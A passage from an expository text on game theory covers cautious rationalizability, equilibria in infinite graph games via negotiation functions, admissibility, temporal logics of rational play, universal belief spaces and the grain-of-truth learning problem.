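With infinitesimals, he does have a reason. Let ε be a positive infinitesimal. Suppose Bob gives probability ε to Ann's passing and then taking, ε² to her passing twice, and the rest to her taking at once. Taking at move 2 is worth 2ε + 2ε² to him, and waiting until move 4 is worth ε + 4ε². Taking at move 2 is better by ε − 2ε², which is tiny but positive. Waiting until move 4 is better than passing twice by ε². Bob only has to believe that Ann's passing twice is far less likely than her passing once, not that it is impossible.

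In the coordination game that Ann may decline, caution also gives the same result as forward induction. Entering and playing down is dominated, so Bob regards it as infinitely less likely than entering and playing up. He therefore plays left, and Ann enters.

The two ideas can still conflict, because a move may be rational for someone who is certain of the other player's response but not for anyone with the slightest doubt. On De Vito's reading of prudent rationalizability, caution then takes priority. When a move doesn't fit the theory, the other players keep believing that the player who made it was cautious, even if they must then assume that player's reasoning is less sophisticated.

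## Games that never end

An operating system or a lift controller is meant to run indefinitely. Computer scientists model such programs as players in a game that goes on forever, each with a goal for the whole course of play, such as eventually answering every request. These games have no last move from which backward induction could start. One can still look for fixed points or eliminate bad strategies, but both methods are harder to use in infinite games.

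### Play on a graph

The players move a token around a finite *graph*, a set of points (vertices) joined by arrows. Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses the next arrow whenever the token is there. At least one arrow leads out of every vertex, possibly back to the same vertex, so the token can always move. A *play* is the infinite path the token follows. A strategy may depend on the whole path so far, so a player can have infinitely many strategies even on a graph with two vertices.

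In Lescanne's infinite games, a play that never ended had no payoff. On a graph no play ends, so payoffs have to depend on infinite paths. Some goals can only be won or lost:

- A *safety* goal is never to visit certain vertices.
- A *reachability* goal is to visit one of certain vertices at least once.
- A *Büchi* goal is to visit certain vertices infinitely often.

In a *mean-payoff* game, each arrow carries a reward for each player, and a player's payoff is the average reward per move in the long run. If the average never settles, the payoff is the lowest level it keeps returning to. No finite sequence of opening moves affects a long-run average or whether a Büchi goal is met. Games whose payoffs have this property are called *prefix-independent*.

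### What each player will accept

*The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) gives an example with three vertices. Ann owns vertex a, where she can leave the token or move it to b. Bob owns b, where he can leave the token or move it to c. The token stays at c forever if it gets there. Both players get 1 if the token reaches c and 0 if it doesn't.

In one Nash equilibrium, Ann moves the token to b and Bob moves it on to c. In another, Ann keeps the token at a forever because Bob would keep it at b. Subgame perfection rules out the second equilibrium, because Bob would do better to move the token on if it ever reached b. When a game has no last move, we can find the subgame-perfect outcomes by tracking the lowest payoff each player would accept.

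A *requirement* λ assigns each vertex a number, the least payoff that the vertex's owner will accept from a play that starts there. A play is *consistent* with λ if the owner of every vertex it visits gets at least that vertex's number.

Suppose all the other players try to hold one player's payoff down. Their strategies are *λ-rational* if, after every history these strategies allow, they also allow some continuation consistent with λ. Play can then always continue in a way that gives every player what they require, if the player being held down eventually goes along with it.

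The *negotiation function* takes one requirement and returns another:

nego(λ)(v) = the lowest payoff to which the others can hold the owner of v, using only λ-rational strategies.

More exactly, we find the most that the owner of v could get against each combination of λ-rational strategies, and then take the greatest lower bound of these amounts. In the example, we start with a requirement λ₀ that demands nothing and apply the function repeatedly.

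| Requirement | At a (Ann) | At b (Bob) | At c (Ann) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ₀ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| λ₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| λ₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every strategy is λ₀-rational, so λ₁ contains what each player can secure against opponents who don't care about their own payoffs. Bob can get 1 by moving to c, but Ann can't be sure of more than 0 at a, because Bob might stay at b. In the next round Bob insists on getting 1 from b, so he must eventually move to c. Ann can therefore secure 1 by moving to b. A further round changes nothing, so λ₂ is a fixed point.

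If play stays forever at a, Ann gets 0, which is consistent with λ₁ but not with λ₂, so the method rules out this Nash outcome. Every play that reaches c is consistent with λ₂. The method therefore predicts that the token will reach c, but not when.

### Fixed points and subgame-perfect outcomes

Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) prove in *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* that this works in general, provided the graph is finite and the game is prefix-independent and has *steady negotiation*. A play is then the outcome of a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is consistent with λ₁, and the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when it is consistent with some fixed point of the negotiation function. Steady negotiation means that whenever the others have any λ-rational strategies against a player, some combination of them is the harshest. Without it, there might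 be an endless series of slightly harsher responses and no harshest one to threaten the player with. Mean-payoff games always have steady negotiation.

Every subgame-perfect equilibrium yields a fixed point of the negotiation function. For each vertex, let λ be the lowest payoff that the equilibrium gives the vertex's owner after any history ending there. Every continuation that the equilibrium prescribes is consistent with λ, so the players' strategies are λ-rational. If the negotiation function raised λ at some vertex, then after some history the owner could secure more than the equilibrium gives them and would gain by deviating, which is impossible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

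For the other direction, the players start with a play that is consistent with a fixed point. If someone deviates, the others switch to the harshest λ-rational response. They are willing to carry it out because it also gives everyone what they require if the deviator stops deviating.

The negotiation function is monotone. When players require higher payoffs, they have fewer acceptable ways to limit another player's payoff, so that player can secure at least as much as before. Tarski's theorem therefore guarantees a least fixed point. A play that meets high requirements also meets lower ones, so the plays consistent with the least fixed point include all the subgame-perfect outcomes. This resembles rationalizability, where the largest self-justifying collection contains all the others.

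A game that never ends can have many subgame-perfect outcomes. In an example from Brice and colleagues, two players each own one vertex, and whoever holds the token can keep it or pass it across. Keeping it gives the holder 0 and the other player 1, while passing it gives both players 2. A player who always passes averages at least 1 whatever the other does, and the subgame-perfect outcomes are exactly the plays in which both players average at least 1.

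Both players would average 2 if they always passed the token, but there is also an equilibrium in which Ann keeps it twice before each pass and Bob passes it straight back. She then averages 1 and he averages 1.5. If she passes sooner, Bob keeps the token until her average has fallen close to 1, then returns to the original pattern. Bob gets nothing while punishing her, but the punishment is temporary, so it doesn't affect his long-run average. If Ann deviates repeatedly, each new punishment can bring her average closer to 1, so she never gains.

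Subgame perfection would rule out a threat by Bob to keep the token forever, since he would then average 0. It doesn't rule out long temporary punishments, because a player who cares only about the long-run average doesn't mind any finite loss. Assuming that players care only about the long-run average may suit a server that has to run for years, but it would be strange for a person.

### A game with no subgame-perfect equilibrium

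Brice and colleagues also describe a mean-payoff game in which Ann and Bob take turns choosing to leave or stay. Once either player leaves, the token remains in the same place forever.

| What happens | Ann gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann leaves | 1 | 1 |
| Bob leaves | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody ever leaves | 0 | 3 |

The requirements at the vertices where Ann and Bob choose go up as follows:

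| Requirement | On Ann's turn | On Bob's turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ₁ | 1 | 2 |
| λ₂ | 2 | 2 |
| λ₃ | 2 | 3 |
| λ₄ | ∞ | ∞ |

At first, each player can secure what they would get by leaving, which is 1 for Ann and 2 for Bob. Once they insist on these amounts, the only acceptable continuation from Bob's turn is for him to leave eventually, so Ann can secure 2 by staying. But if Ann insists on 2, she can never leave, and Bob can then get 3 by staying forever. When he insists on 3, no play satisfies both players, since he gets 3 only if Ann gets 0. The requirements become infinite, and the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

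Unlike Holmes and Moriarty, Ann and Bob can see each other's choices, and every finite version of their game can be solved by backward induction. The endless version causes trouble because the payoffs jump: Bob gets 2 if he leaves after a million turns or a billion, but 3 if he never leaves.

A theorist can relax the definition by letting players ignore small gains. In an *ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium*, no player can ever gain more than ε by deviating. This doesn't help much here if players can't randomise. Every deviation in the argument above gains the player 1, so ε must be at least 1.

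Randomisation helps much more. Suppose Bob always leaves, and Ann leaves with a small probability δ on each of her turns. If Bob tried to stay forever, Ann would eventually leave and he would get 1, so he does better by leaving at once. Ann could gain only δ by never leaving. The players can therefore make ε as small as they like, though not zero. Nobody has yet proved that this is possible in every mean-payoff game. Brice thinks a variant of the negotiation function might settle the question, because in the known examples players need only a tiny probability of some action to deter others from deviating forever.

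### Guessing the answer

The examples so far reached a fixed point after a few rounds, but in other mean-payoff games the rounds never end. Brice and colleagues give an example in which Bob can hold Ann's payoff below 2 only by sending the token to a part of the graph with two loops. A third player, who always gets 0, decides what share of the time the token spends on each loop. If the share on the first loop is x, Ann gets 2 − x and Bob gets 2 − 2x.

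If Bob insists on r, then x can be at most 1 − r/2, so Ann gets at least 1 + r/2. The game is symmetric, so Bob can then insist on 1 + r/2 as well, which raises Ann's requirement again. Starting from 1, the requirements are 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. They approach 2 but never reach it, so a computer that repeated the procedure until nothing changed would run forever.

A person can see that the limit is 2, but finding it by computer requires a general method. Brice and colleagues first showed that the negotiation function consists of finitely many linear pieces, so a computer can calculate its fixed points directly from a description of those pieces. Researchers later found a faster approach that relies on any fixed point being sufficient.

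The *constrained existence problem* is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within a stated range. One can guess a number for each vertex, then check that the numbers form a fixed point and that some play consistent with them has payoffs in the right ranges. The guess need not be the least fixed point, because every play consistent with a fixed point is a subgame-perfect outcome. For mean-payoff games, one also has to prove that if the answer is yes, some suitable guess is short enough to write down.

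The class NP consists of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Brice (2025) shows in the thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* that the constrained existence problem for subgame-perfect equilibria in mean-payoff games is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in NP. The same is true for *parity* games, a general class of win-or-lose games in which the outcome depends on which vertices the token visits infinitely often. The result greatly improved on the exponential-time method already known for parity games, but it doesn't provide an efficient algorithm, because nobody knows a fast way to solve every NP-complete problem.

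The constrained existence problem is harder with other ways of adding up rewards. In an *energy* game, each player has to keep a running total from falling below zero, and Brice proves that no algorithm can solve the problem for all such games.

### Ignoring endless deviations

In a *weak subgame-perfect equilibrium*, no player can gain after any history by changing their strategy at finitely many points. It is enough to check changes at a single point, by the same argument as for the one-deviation property. For example, "stop every day" is a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium for the lone player who does best by never stopping.

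Brice's *weak negotiation function* is simpler than the original. To find the new requirement at a vertex, we look at each arrow leading out of it and find the owner's worst payoff among the consistent plays that could follow. The requirement is the highest of these worst payoffs:

wnego(λ)(v) = the maximum, over arrows from v to w, of the owner's lowest payoff from any λ-consistent play starting at w.

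If there is no lowest payoff, the greatest lower bound takes its place. Seven used a rule of the same form for ties in finite games. The definition doesn't mention λ-rational strategies because there is no need to consider how the other players would respond to an endless series of deviations.

In the game of staying and leaving, the first two rounds give the same requirements as before, ending with 2 for each player. If Bob stays on his turn, he leaves later in every consistent continuation and gets 2. His requirement therefore remains at 2 instead of rising to 3, and the procedure has reached a fixed point. Ann always stays and Bob always leaves. Bob could get 3 by never leaving, but he would have to change his plan at infinitely many turns.

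Brice proves that the fixed points of this function describe weak subgame-perfect equilibria, just as the original function's fixed points describe subgame-perfect equilibria. The theorem also covers games that aren't prefix-independent if a shared beginning never changes which of two continuations a player prefers, though it still requires a form of steady negotiation. The theorem implies that the constrained existence problem for weak equilibria in mean-payoff games is NP-complete too, which was not known before.

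Weak subgame-perfect equilibria exist in every prefix-independent game, and Brice gives a much shorter proof for mean-payoff games. After each round, every vertex has an arrow that was best for its owner given the previous requirements. Brice shows that if ties are always broken by keeping the earlier arrow, following the arrows produces a play consistent with the current requirements, so a consistent play exists after every round. The requirements therefore cannot grow to infinity, because they would eventually exceed the largest possible payoff and no play could be consistent with them.

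Weak equilibria are guaranteed to exist, but Bob still has a reason to deviate, which the weak definition leaves out because acting on it takes forever. Yet Bob can decide never to leave as easily as he can decide to leave tomorrow. Some researchers turned to weak equilibria because attempts to compute ordinary ones had failed, but that reason is much weaker now that both problems are known to be NP-complete.

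### Eliminating strategies

In 2007, Dietmar Berwanger extended the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies to games on graphs. A strategy that isn't weakly dominated is called *admissible*. In finite games the result can depend on the order of removal, so his procedure removes all players' weakly dominated strategies at once in each round.

One round of elimination solves the game with three vertices. Staying at a forever always gives Ann 0, while moving to b gives her 0 or 1 depending on Bob, so staying forever is weakly dominated. Any plan of Bob's to stay at b forever is also weakly dominated. All the remaining strategies take the token to c. Unlike with the negotiation function, Ann doesn't need to predict what Bob will do, because moving to b never gives her less than staying at a.

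With infinitely many strategies, however, elimination can remove everything, as it could when a single player picked a number strictly between 0 and 1. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example on a graph, in which one player can go round a loop any number of times before leaving. The payoff is the number of loops completed, or 0 if the player never leaves. Completing one more loop before leaving always gives a higher payoff, so the first round of elimination would remove every strategy.

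Berwanger proved that this can't happen when players can only win or lose. Infinite chains of better and better strategies may still exist, but each inadmissible strategy is dominated by an admissible one. For *ω-regular* goals, a broad class that includes safety, reachability and Büchi goals, the procedure stops after finitely many rounds and leaves every player with at least one strategy.

Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas (2013) study these goals in *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games*. After any history, a player can guarantee a win, can win only with the others' help, or cannot win at all. An admissible strategy never moves its player from a better situation to a worse one. For safety goals, every strategy that meets this condition is admissible, if the description of each position includes who has already lost. A computer can therefore delete every move that worsens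 the situation of the player making it, reassess the positions, and repeat.

A game much like one of their examples shows how the rounds build on each other. Ann and Bob each have a forbidden vertex that they must keep the token from ever visiting. Ann can pass the token to Bob or send it through both forbidden vertices and back to herself. Bob can return the token to Ann either directly or through her forbidden vertex.

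- In the first round, we remove Ann's strategies that use the side road while she can still win, because the side road makes her lose and passing to Bob might not. Once she has lost, all her choices are equally good, so she might use it.
- In the second round, Bob can be sure of winning if he always returns the token. If he makes Ann lose, she might then take the side road and make him lose too. We therefore remove the strategies in which he sends the token to her forbidden vertex.

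The players now pass the token back and forth forever, and both win. Bob spares Ann because he can't predict what she would do once she had nothing left to lose.

Berwanger's general method for finding the surviving strategies could take time that grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2^n)). Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas found a much better one. It can decide whether some combination of surviving strategies makes all the players in one group win and all those in another lose, using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. For safety and reachability goals, this problem is as hard as any solvable with polynomial memory. It is easier for Büchi goals, because the method needs to solve only a polynomial number of parity games.

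### Elimination with numerical payoffs

Berwanger's result that admissible strategies always exist no longer holds when payoffs are numbers. Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues show that they still exist if, after every history, each player has one strategy that secures the highest payoff the player can guarantee and another that achieves the highest payoff possible with the others' help. Mean-payoff games meet this condition, but the one-player game with the loop doesn't, because its possible payoffs have no upper limit.

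They also give a test for admissibility that looks at each history where the player has to move. A strategy passes at that history if it meets either of two conditions:

- With the others' help, the strategy could earn more than the player could guarantee from there.
- The strategy earns exactly what the player could guarantee, and no other strategy offers a chance of more while keeping the same guarantee.

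A strategy is admissible if it passes the test at every history it allows. For mean payoffs, checking whether a finite-memory strategy is admissible is in both NP and coNP, so either answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly.

Even when admissible strategies exist, they may not dominate the strategies that elimination removes. In the earlier game, where Ann and Bob can stay or leave, Ann would do at least as well to leave on her eleventh turn as on her tenth, and better if Bob leaves in between. Each plan to leave is therefore dominated by a plan to leave one turn later. Never leaving is Ann's only admissible strategy, but it dominates none of the others, because if Bob never leaves, it gives her 0 and they give her 1.

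If we go on eliminating strategies anyway, the result is absurd. The first round leaves Bob with two strategies, leaving at once and never leaving. Since Ann will never leave, the second round removes leaving at once, which would give Bob 2 instead of 3. Both players now stay forever and Ann gets 0. She would prefer to leave on any turn, but the first round removed every strategy in which she does. I think this is a good reason not to read iterated elimination as a theory of rational play in mean-payoff games. Iterated elimination is also hard to compute in these games, because the players' goals can interact in complicated ways.

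### Logics that describe rational players

Computer scientists often use *temporal logics*, formal languages for statements about what happens over time, to prove that a system has some property. In *alternating-time temporal logic*, or ATL, one can state that a group of players has strategies that make something happen whatever the others do. In the game with three vertices, "Ann can make the token reach c" is false in ATL, because Bob might stay at b. Because ATL makes no assumptions about what the other players want, it avoids the circularity of players predicting one another.

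*Reasoning about Temporal Properties of Rational Play*, by Bulling, Jamroga and Dix, introduces ATL with plausibility, an extension of ATL in which users can specify which combinations of strategies count as rational, such as the Nash equilibria or the combinations of undominated strategies. The logic then describes what players can achieve if everyone keeps to the specified combinations. In the three-vertex game, Ann can make the token reach c if only admissible strategies count as rational. People can use the logic to compare ideas of rationality in a common language, but it doesn't determine which one is right.

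The extra freedom also makes statements harder to check. Jamroga and Bulling show in *Model Checking Rational Play* that checking them is Δ₃ᴾ-complete. Δ₃ᴾ is the class of problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to questions from a level above NP.

A logic from 2025 called R-ATL assumes a much weaker form of rationality. It describes what a group can enforce if none of its members uses a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that some other strategy beats whatever everyone else does. Players can follow this rule without any beliefs about each other, as Plato's soldier at Delium could when he decided to run. But the rule often excludes very little. At the start of the four-move game, for example, no strategy is strictly dominated, so the rule allows Ann and Bob to do anything.

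An equilibrium can also be defined in the logic itself. Guelev (2026), in *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts*, adds a symbol for preference to a version of ATL that keeps track of the strategies players have adopted. The formula for a Nash equilibrium then closely follows the usual definition in words. Guelev translates such formulas into a logic without the preference symbol, for which checking methods already exist. The translation works only if each player's preferences sort the possible plays into finitely many classes, which excludes most mean-payoff games. Guelev doesn't claim the resulting method is the fastest available.

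*Rational verification* is the problem of checking whether a given program will do its job against every rational response from the other players. A response is rational if it forms a Nash equilibrium or a subgame-perfect equilibrium among those players, given what the program does. A related problem, *rational synthesis*, is to find a program that passes such a test. In a variant that uses admissibility, the program must succeed against all the others' admissible strategies. Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues show that an algorithm can solve this variant for several kinds of numerical payoff, but they leave the case of mean payoffs open.

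Unlike R-ATL, rational verification has to handle fully circular reasoning, because whether one player's response is rational depends on the others' responses. It also accepts useless programs when the other players have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, because any statement about all their equilibria is then trivially true.

To close the loophole, Brice's thesis proposes testing a program against responses that are as rational as possible. These are the ε-subgame-perfect equilibria for the smallest ε at which any exist. In mean-payoff games, this problem is complete for Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to questions in NP.

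This makes the test meaningful again, but it may not narrow down the results. In the game of staying and leaving, the smallest ε is 1 if players don't randomise. With an ε that large, Ann may leave at once although she could gain 1 by waiting for Bob to leave, Bob may leave although he could gain 1 by staying forever, or both may stay although Ann could gain 1 by leaving. All three results in the table are then possible, so we can't predict which will occur by assuming that the players are as rational as possible.

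## Whether players can hold complete models of one another

Every method so far assumes that Ann can have beliefs about Bob, including beliefs about what he believes about her. A full description of her beliefs would then contain a description of his, which would contain a description of hers, and so on. The Holmes story avoided this regress by using only four types, which left out almost everything the two men might have believed. It is less clear whether any description could be complete, or whether players could form accurate beliefs about each other by observing play.

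### Belief hierarchies

Ann's *first-order belief* assigns probabilities to Bob's strategies. Her *second-order belief* assigns probabilities to combinations of Bob's strategy and his first-order belief about her. Her third-order belief also covers his second-order belief, and the sequence continues without end. Game theorists call this sequence a *belief hierarchy*.

The second level has to pair Bob's moves with his beliefs because Ann can't judge whether he is rational without knowing which move goes with which belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play a coordination game in which both get 1 for up and left or for down and right. Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that Bob will play left. She also thinks he is equally likely to be certain that she will play up and to think there is an 80% chance that she will play down. Left is rational for him only if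 he expects up. Given only these two beliefs, the probability she assigns to his being rational could be anything from 40% to 60%. In the example it is 60%, because she is sure he will play left if he expects up.

A hierarchy is *coherent* if its levels agree. For instance, Ann's second-order belief, which covers both Bob's strategies and his beliefs, must give his strategies the same probabilities as her first-order belief does.

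Harsanyi introduced types in 1967 as a short way of describing hierarchies of beliefs. Each of Ann's types comes with probabilities for Bob's strategies and types, and each of Bob's types comes with probabilities for hers. Together, these determine every level of her beliefs. But any list of types may leave out some hierarchies. In the example above, Ann has only one type, so the list leaves out every hierarchy in which Bob is uncertain what she believes.

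### A space that contains every hierarchy

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in 1985, and Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel in 1993, built spaces of types that leave out no coherent hierarchy, provided coherence is itself common belief. The construction has three steps:

1. Take all of Ann's coherent hierarchies. A theorem of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov turns a coherent sequence of probability distributions, each covering one more level than the last, into a single distribution over all the levels. Ann's hierarchy therefore determines what she believes about Bob's strategy and his entire hierarchy together.
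2. Remove any hierarchy in which she thinks Bob's might be incoherent. Then remove any in which she thinks he might have a hierarchy just removed, and continue without end.
3. Call the remaining hierarchies types. Each type of Ann's now corresponds to exactly one distribution over Bob's strategies and types, and every such distribution corresponds to one of her types.

If T is a player's set of types, S the set of strategies and Δ(X) the set of probability distributions over X, the result is

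T(Ann) ≅ Δ(S(Bob) × T(Bob)),

and the same with the names exchanged. The sign ≅ means that the two sides match one to one. This is a circular definition that has a solution.

Kolmogorov's step can fail in a space without enough structure, so both constructions rely on topological assumptions about the space of things the players are uncertain about. Mertens and Zamir assume that this space is compact. Brandenburger and Dekel assume that it is *Polish*. This means that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, and that one can define distances so that any sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. A finite set of strategies meets both assumptions. These assumptions don't prevent the trouble that Zoble found with infinite games, which came from irregular payoffs.

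### A belief that nobody can hold

The construction works for probabilities but, according to the encyclopedia's entry, no similar universal structure exists for models in which players simply consider some states possible and rule out others. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found a combination of beliefs that such models can't contain: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

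An *assumption* here is a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. If Bob considers exactly three states possible, he assumes that the actual state is one of those three, and he believes everything that follows from this. To see the paradox, let C be the claim that Ann believes Bob's assumption is wrong. In the combination above, Ann believes that Bob assumes C.

- Suppose C is true. Ann is aware of her own beliefs, so she believes C. She also believes that C is what Bob assumes, so she believes his assumption is right. Then she doesn't believe it is wrong, and C is false.
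- Suppose C is false. Ann is aware that she doesn't believe Bob's assumption is wrong, so she believes C is false. Since she believes that C is what he assumes, she believes his assumption is wrong, and C is true.

A more exact version does not assume that Ann is aware of her own beliefs. Each player has a set of states, and each state comes with a list of the other player's states that the player considers possible there. Let D be the set of Ann's states x such that Bob does not consider x possible in any of the states of his that Ann considers possible at x.

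Suppose that at x Ann believes Bob assumes D. Then in every state of Bob's that she considers possible, he considers exactly the states in D possible. If x is in D, he considers x possible in all of these states of his, so by definition x isn't in D. If x isn't in D, he considers x possible in none of them, so by definition x is in D. Both cases are contradictory, so Ann has no state in which she believes that Bob assumes D.

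Brandenburger and Keisler say that a model has a hole if some statement about one player is true in at least one state, but the other player never assumes it. They prove that every model has a hole at one of these statements:

- A statement that is always true.
- Bob rules out nothing.
- Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing.
- Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing.
- Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.
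- Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

A simpler argument already showed that players can't assume every possible *set* of states. If Bob has three states, they form seven non-empty sets, so Ann needs at least seven states to assume them all. Bob then needs at least 127 states to assume all the non-empty sets of her states, but he has only three. Infinite sets don't help, because any set has more subsets than members. Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem applies even if players never need to think about arbitrary sets, because anyone who can follow the players' reasoning can understand the six statements.

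The paradox arises only if Bob has one strongest belief, and it fails if he merely believes C among other things. It also requires negation. Brandenburger and Keisler construct models in which players can assume every possible statement built from "and", "or", "all", "some", "believes" and "assumes", without "not". In these models the players can assume every non-empty compact set of states. The universal type space avoids the paradox for a similar reason. The states that a probability distribution doesn't rule out form a closed set, which includes its own boundary, but a set defined by a negation, such as D, need not be closed.

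Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that if players can use the same tools as the theorist, they can think about some statements they can't assume. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether any logic can express rationality and belief in rationality, have complete models for every game, and still support the standard solutions.

### Cautious players in a complete structure

Missing beliefs can change how a game ends, as the "lady's choice" convention did. According to Friedenberg and Keisler (2020), modern treatments of repeated elimination assume a complete type structure for this reason. *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) examines the effect of completeness when players are cautious.

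They give each player a ranked list of hypotheses, each infinitely more likely than the next, which serves the same purpose as De Vito's infinitesimals. A player now *assumes* a claim if they consider it infinitely more likely than its opposite. A rational player chooses the best strategy under the first hypothesis and uses later ones to break ties, and the list as a whole must cover every possibility.

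One of their examples has the same structure as the coordination game that Ann can decline for a payoff of 2. Suppose Ann has only one possible type, which expects Bob to play right and considers left infinitely less likely. Declining is then her only rational strategy. Bob can assume she is rational and still rank her irrational strategies in any order of likelihood. If he thinks "enter and play down" is more likely than "enter and play up", he plays right, as she expected. Both players are rational and assume each other's rationality at every level, and Ann declines.

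If we now add a type of Ann that expects Bob to play left, it is rational for that type to enter and play up. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must now expect her to play up when she enters, so he plays left, as in De Vito's account of cautious players. Bob's choice has changed because we added a belief that Ann doesn't actually hold.

A complete structure contains all such types. Brandenburger and colleagues also require it to contain at least one type that isn't cautious, because if Ann considers everything possible, she should consider it possible that Bob does not. They prove that in a complete structure, the strategies players can choose if they are rational and have m levels of assumption of rationality are exactly those that survive m + 1 rounds of removing all weakly dominated strategies.

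*Admissibility in Games* shows that no state of a complete structure remains when m grows without end, provided that Ann is not indifferent between all outcomes and the link between types and beliefs is continuous. Each further level of assumption excludes some of Bob's types that met every earlier level. Because Ann is cautious, her list must include all of these excluded types, with those excluded at an earlier level placed later. Her list is finite, so it cannot hold the infinitely many hypotheses that infinitely many levels would require.

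The practical loss is small. In a finite game, elimination stops after finitely many rounds, so assumption of rationality up to some finite level m already gives the final set of strategies. But common assumption of rationality, which has no limit on the levels, can't justify that set in such a structure.

### Learning with a grain of truth

A complete structure contains every belief, accurate or not, and nothing in it leads a player towards the accurate ones, though experience in a long game might. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, see each other's moves, and know their own payoffs but not necessarily anyone else's. Each player starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the others' strategies. The player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and always plays a best reply to them.

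Let μ be the actual probability distribution over courses of play, given everyone's real strategies, and let μᵢ be the distribution that player i expects. Kalai and Lehrer require that

if μ(E) > 0, then μᵢ(E) > 0, for every event E and every player i.

A player meets this condition if the prior gives some positive weight, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, which Kalai and Lehrer called a *grain of truth*. They proved that for any ε above zero, play almost surely reaches a point after which it closely resembles an *ε-Nash equilibrium* of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies.

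A short calculation shows why a small weight is enough. Suppose Bob's strategy involves no chance, and Ann's prior gives it a weight of 1/1000. Each time Bob makes a move that Ann thought had a probability of one half or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles that weight. No other observation lowers it, and it can never exceed 1, so Bob can surprise her in this way at most nine times, however long they play.

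It is hard to find a set of strategies that gives every player a grain of truth. Each player's prior must assign positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, and those strategies are best replies to the others' own priors. The set must therefore contain the best replies to beliefs about its own members. Finding a large set of this kind is the *grain of truth problem*.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player believes the other is using one of the strategies "cooperate until round t or until someone defects, then defect forever", where t can be any round or never. Once anyone has defected, each player expects only defection and should defect. Before that, the best plan is to cooperate until the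 other player seems likely enough to defect soon. This plan is also one of the strategies in the set, so players who use it eventually either cooperate forever or defect forever.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this example fails if the set of strategies also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. If Bob might be playing tit-for-tat, Ann may want to offer cooperation again after both have defected, but no strategy in the set does that.

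### Beating a predictor

Matching pennies shows why larger sets tend to fail. In each round, Ann gets 1 if the two coins match and Bob gets 1 if they differ. Suppose Bob uses a program that predicts Ann's next coin from past rounds and shows the opposite. If Ann has a copy of the program, she can run it first and show the same coin as Bob. She then wins every round, and the program never predicts her coin correctly.

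Bob can't give any weight in his prior to Ann's strategy of simulating him, even though it is only slightly more complicated than his own. If he gave it any weight, he would learn to predict her and would stop losing, which contradicts the fact that she always matches him.

The same thing happens with whole classes of programs. Suppose each player considers every program that needs at most a million steps per move. Weighing all their predictions takes far more than a million steps, so the player's own program will generally fall outside the class. The same is true with a higher limit. The players also can't consider exactly those programs that always produce a move, because no program can list them all without including some that run forever. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than its environment, but two players can't each be more powerful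 than the other.

In matching pennies, the players cannot both have a grain of truth if the class contains only strategies without randomness. If they did, each would eventually predict the other's coin almost perfectly. Ann would then match Bob's coin in the same round that Bob avoided matching hers, which is impossible. The class must therefore include some random strategies, but a player who maximises expected payoff has a reason to randomise only when two moves are exactly equally good.

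### The impossibility results of Nachbar and of Foster and Young

John Nachbar turned this conflict into general theorems in 1997 and 2005. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his assumptions. The players repeat a game in which nobody has a weakly dominant action, and in which the most a player can guarantee with a fixed action is less than the level to which the others can hold that player down. Matching pennies qualifies, and the prisoner's dilemma doesn't, because defecting is always better there. No class of strategies can then meet all four of these conditions:

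- Learnability: each player learns to predict the others.
- Caution and symmetry: if a strategy is in the class, so are simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with the names of the actions exchanged.
- Purity: for every random strategy in the class, there is a strategy without randomness that always picks an action to which the random one gives at least some fixed positive probability.
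- Consistency: each player always has an almost-best reply in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 with a different argument. They add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff, and the random amounts reduce the probability of an exact tie to zero. So the players don't randomise, and if they could predict each other, the one about to lose would do better by switching sides. With probability 1, they neither learn to predict each other nor converge to a Nash equilibrium.

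Harsanyi's account of mixed strategies uses similar random changes in payoffs to explain why the opponent can't predict what a player will do. Foster and Young instead keep the payoffs the same throughout a long game, so the opponent has time to learn how the player behaves.

### Reflective oracles

Players can avoid these problems if they have a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the same device. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced such devices, called *reflective oracles*, in 2015.

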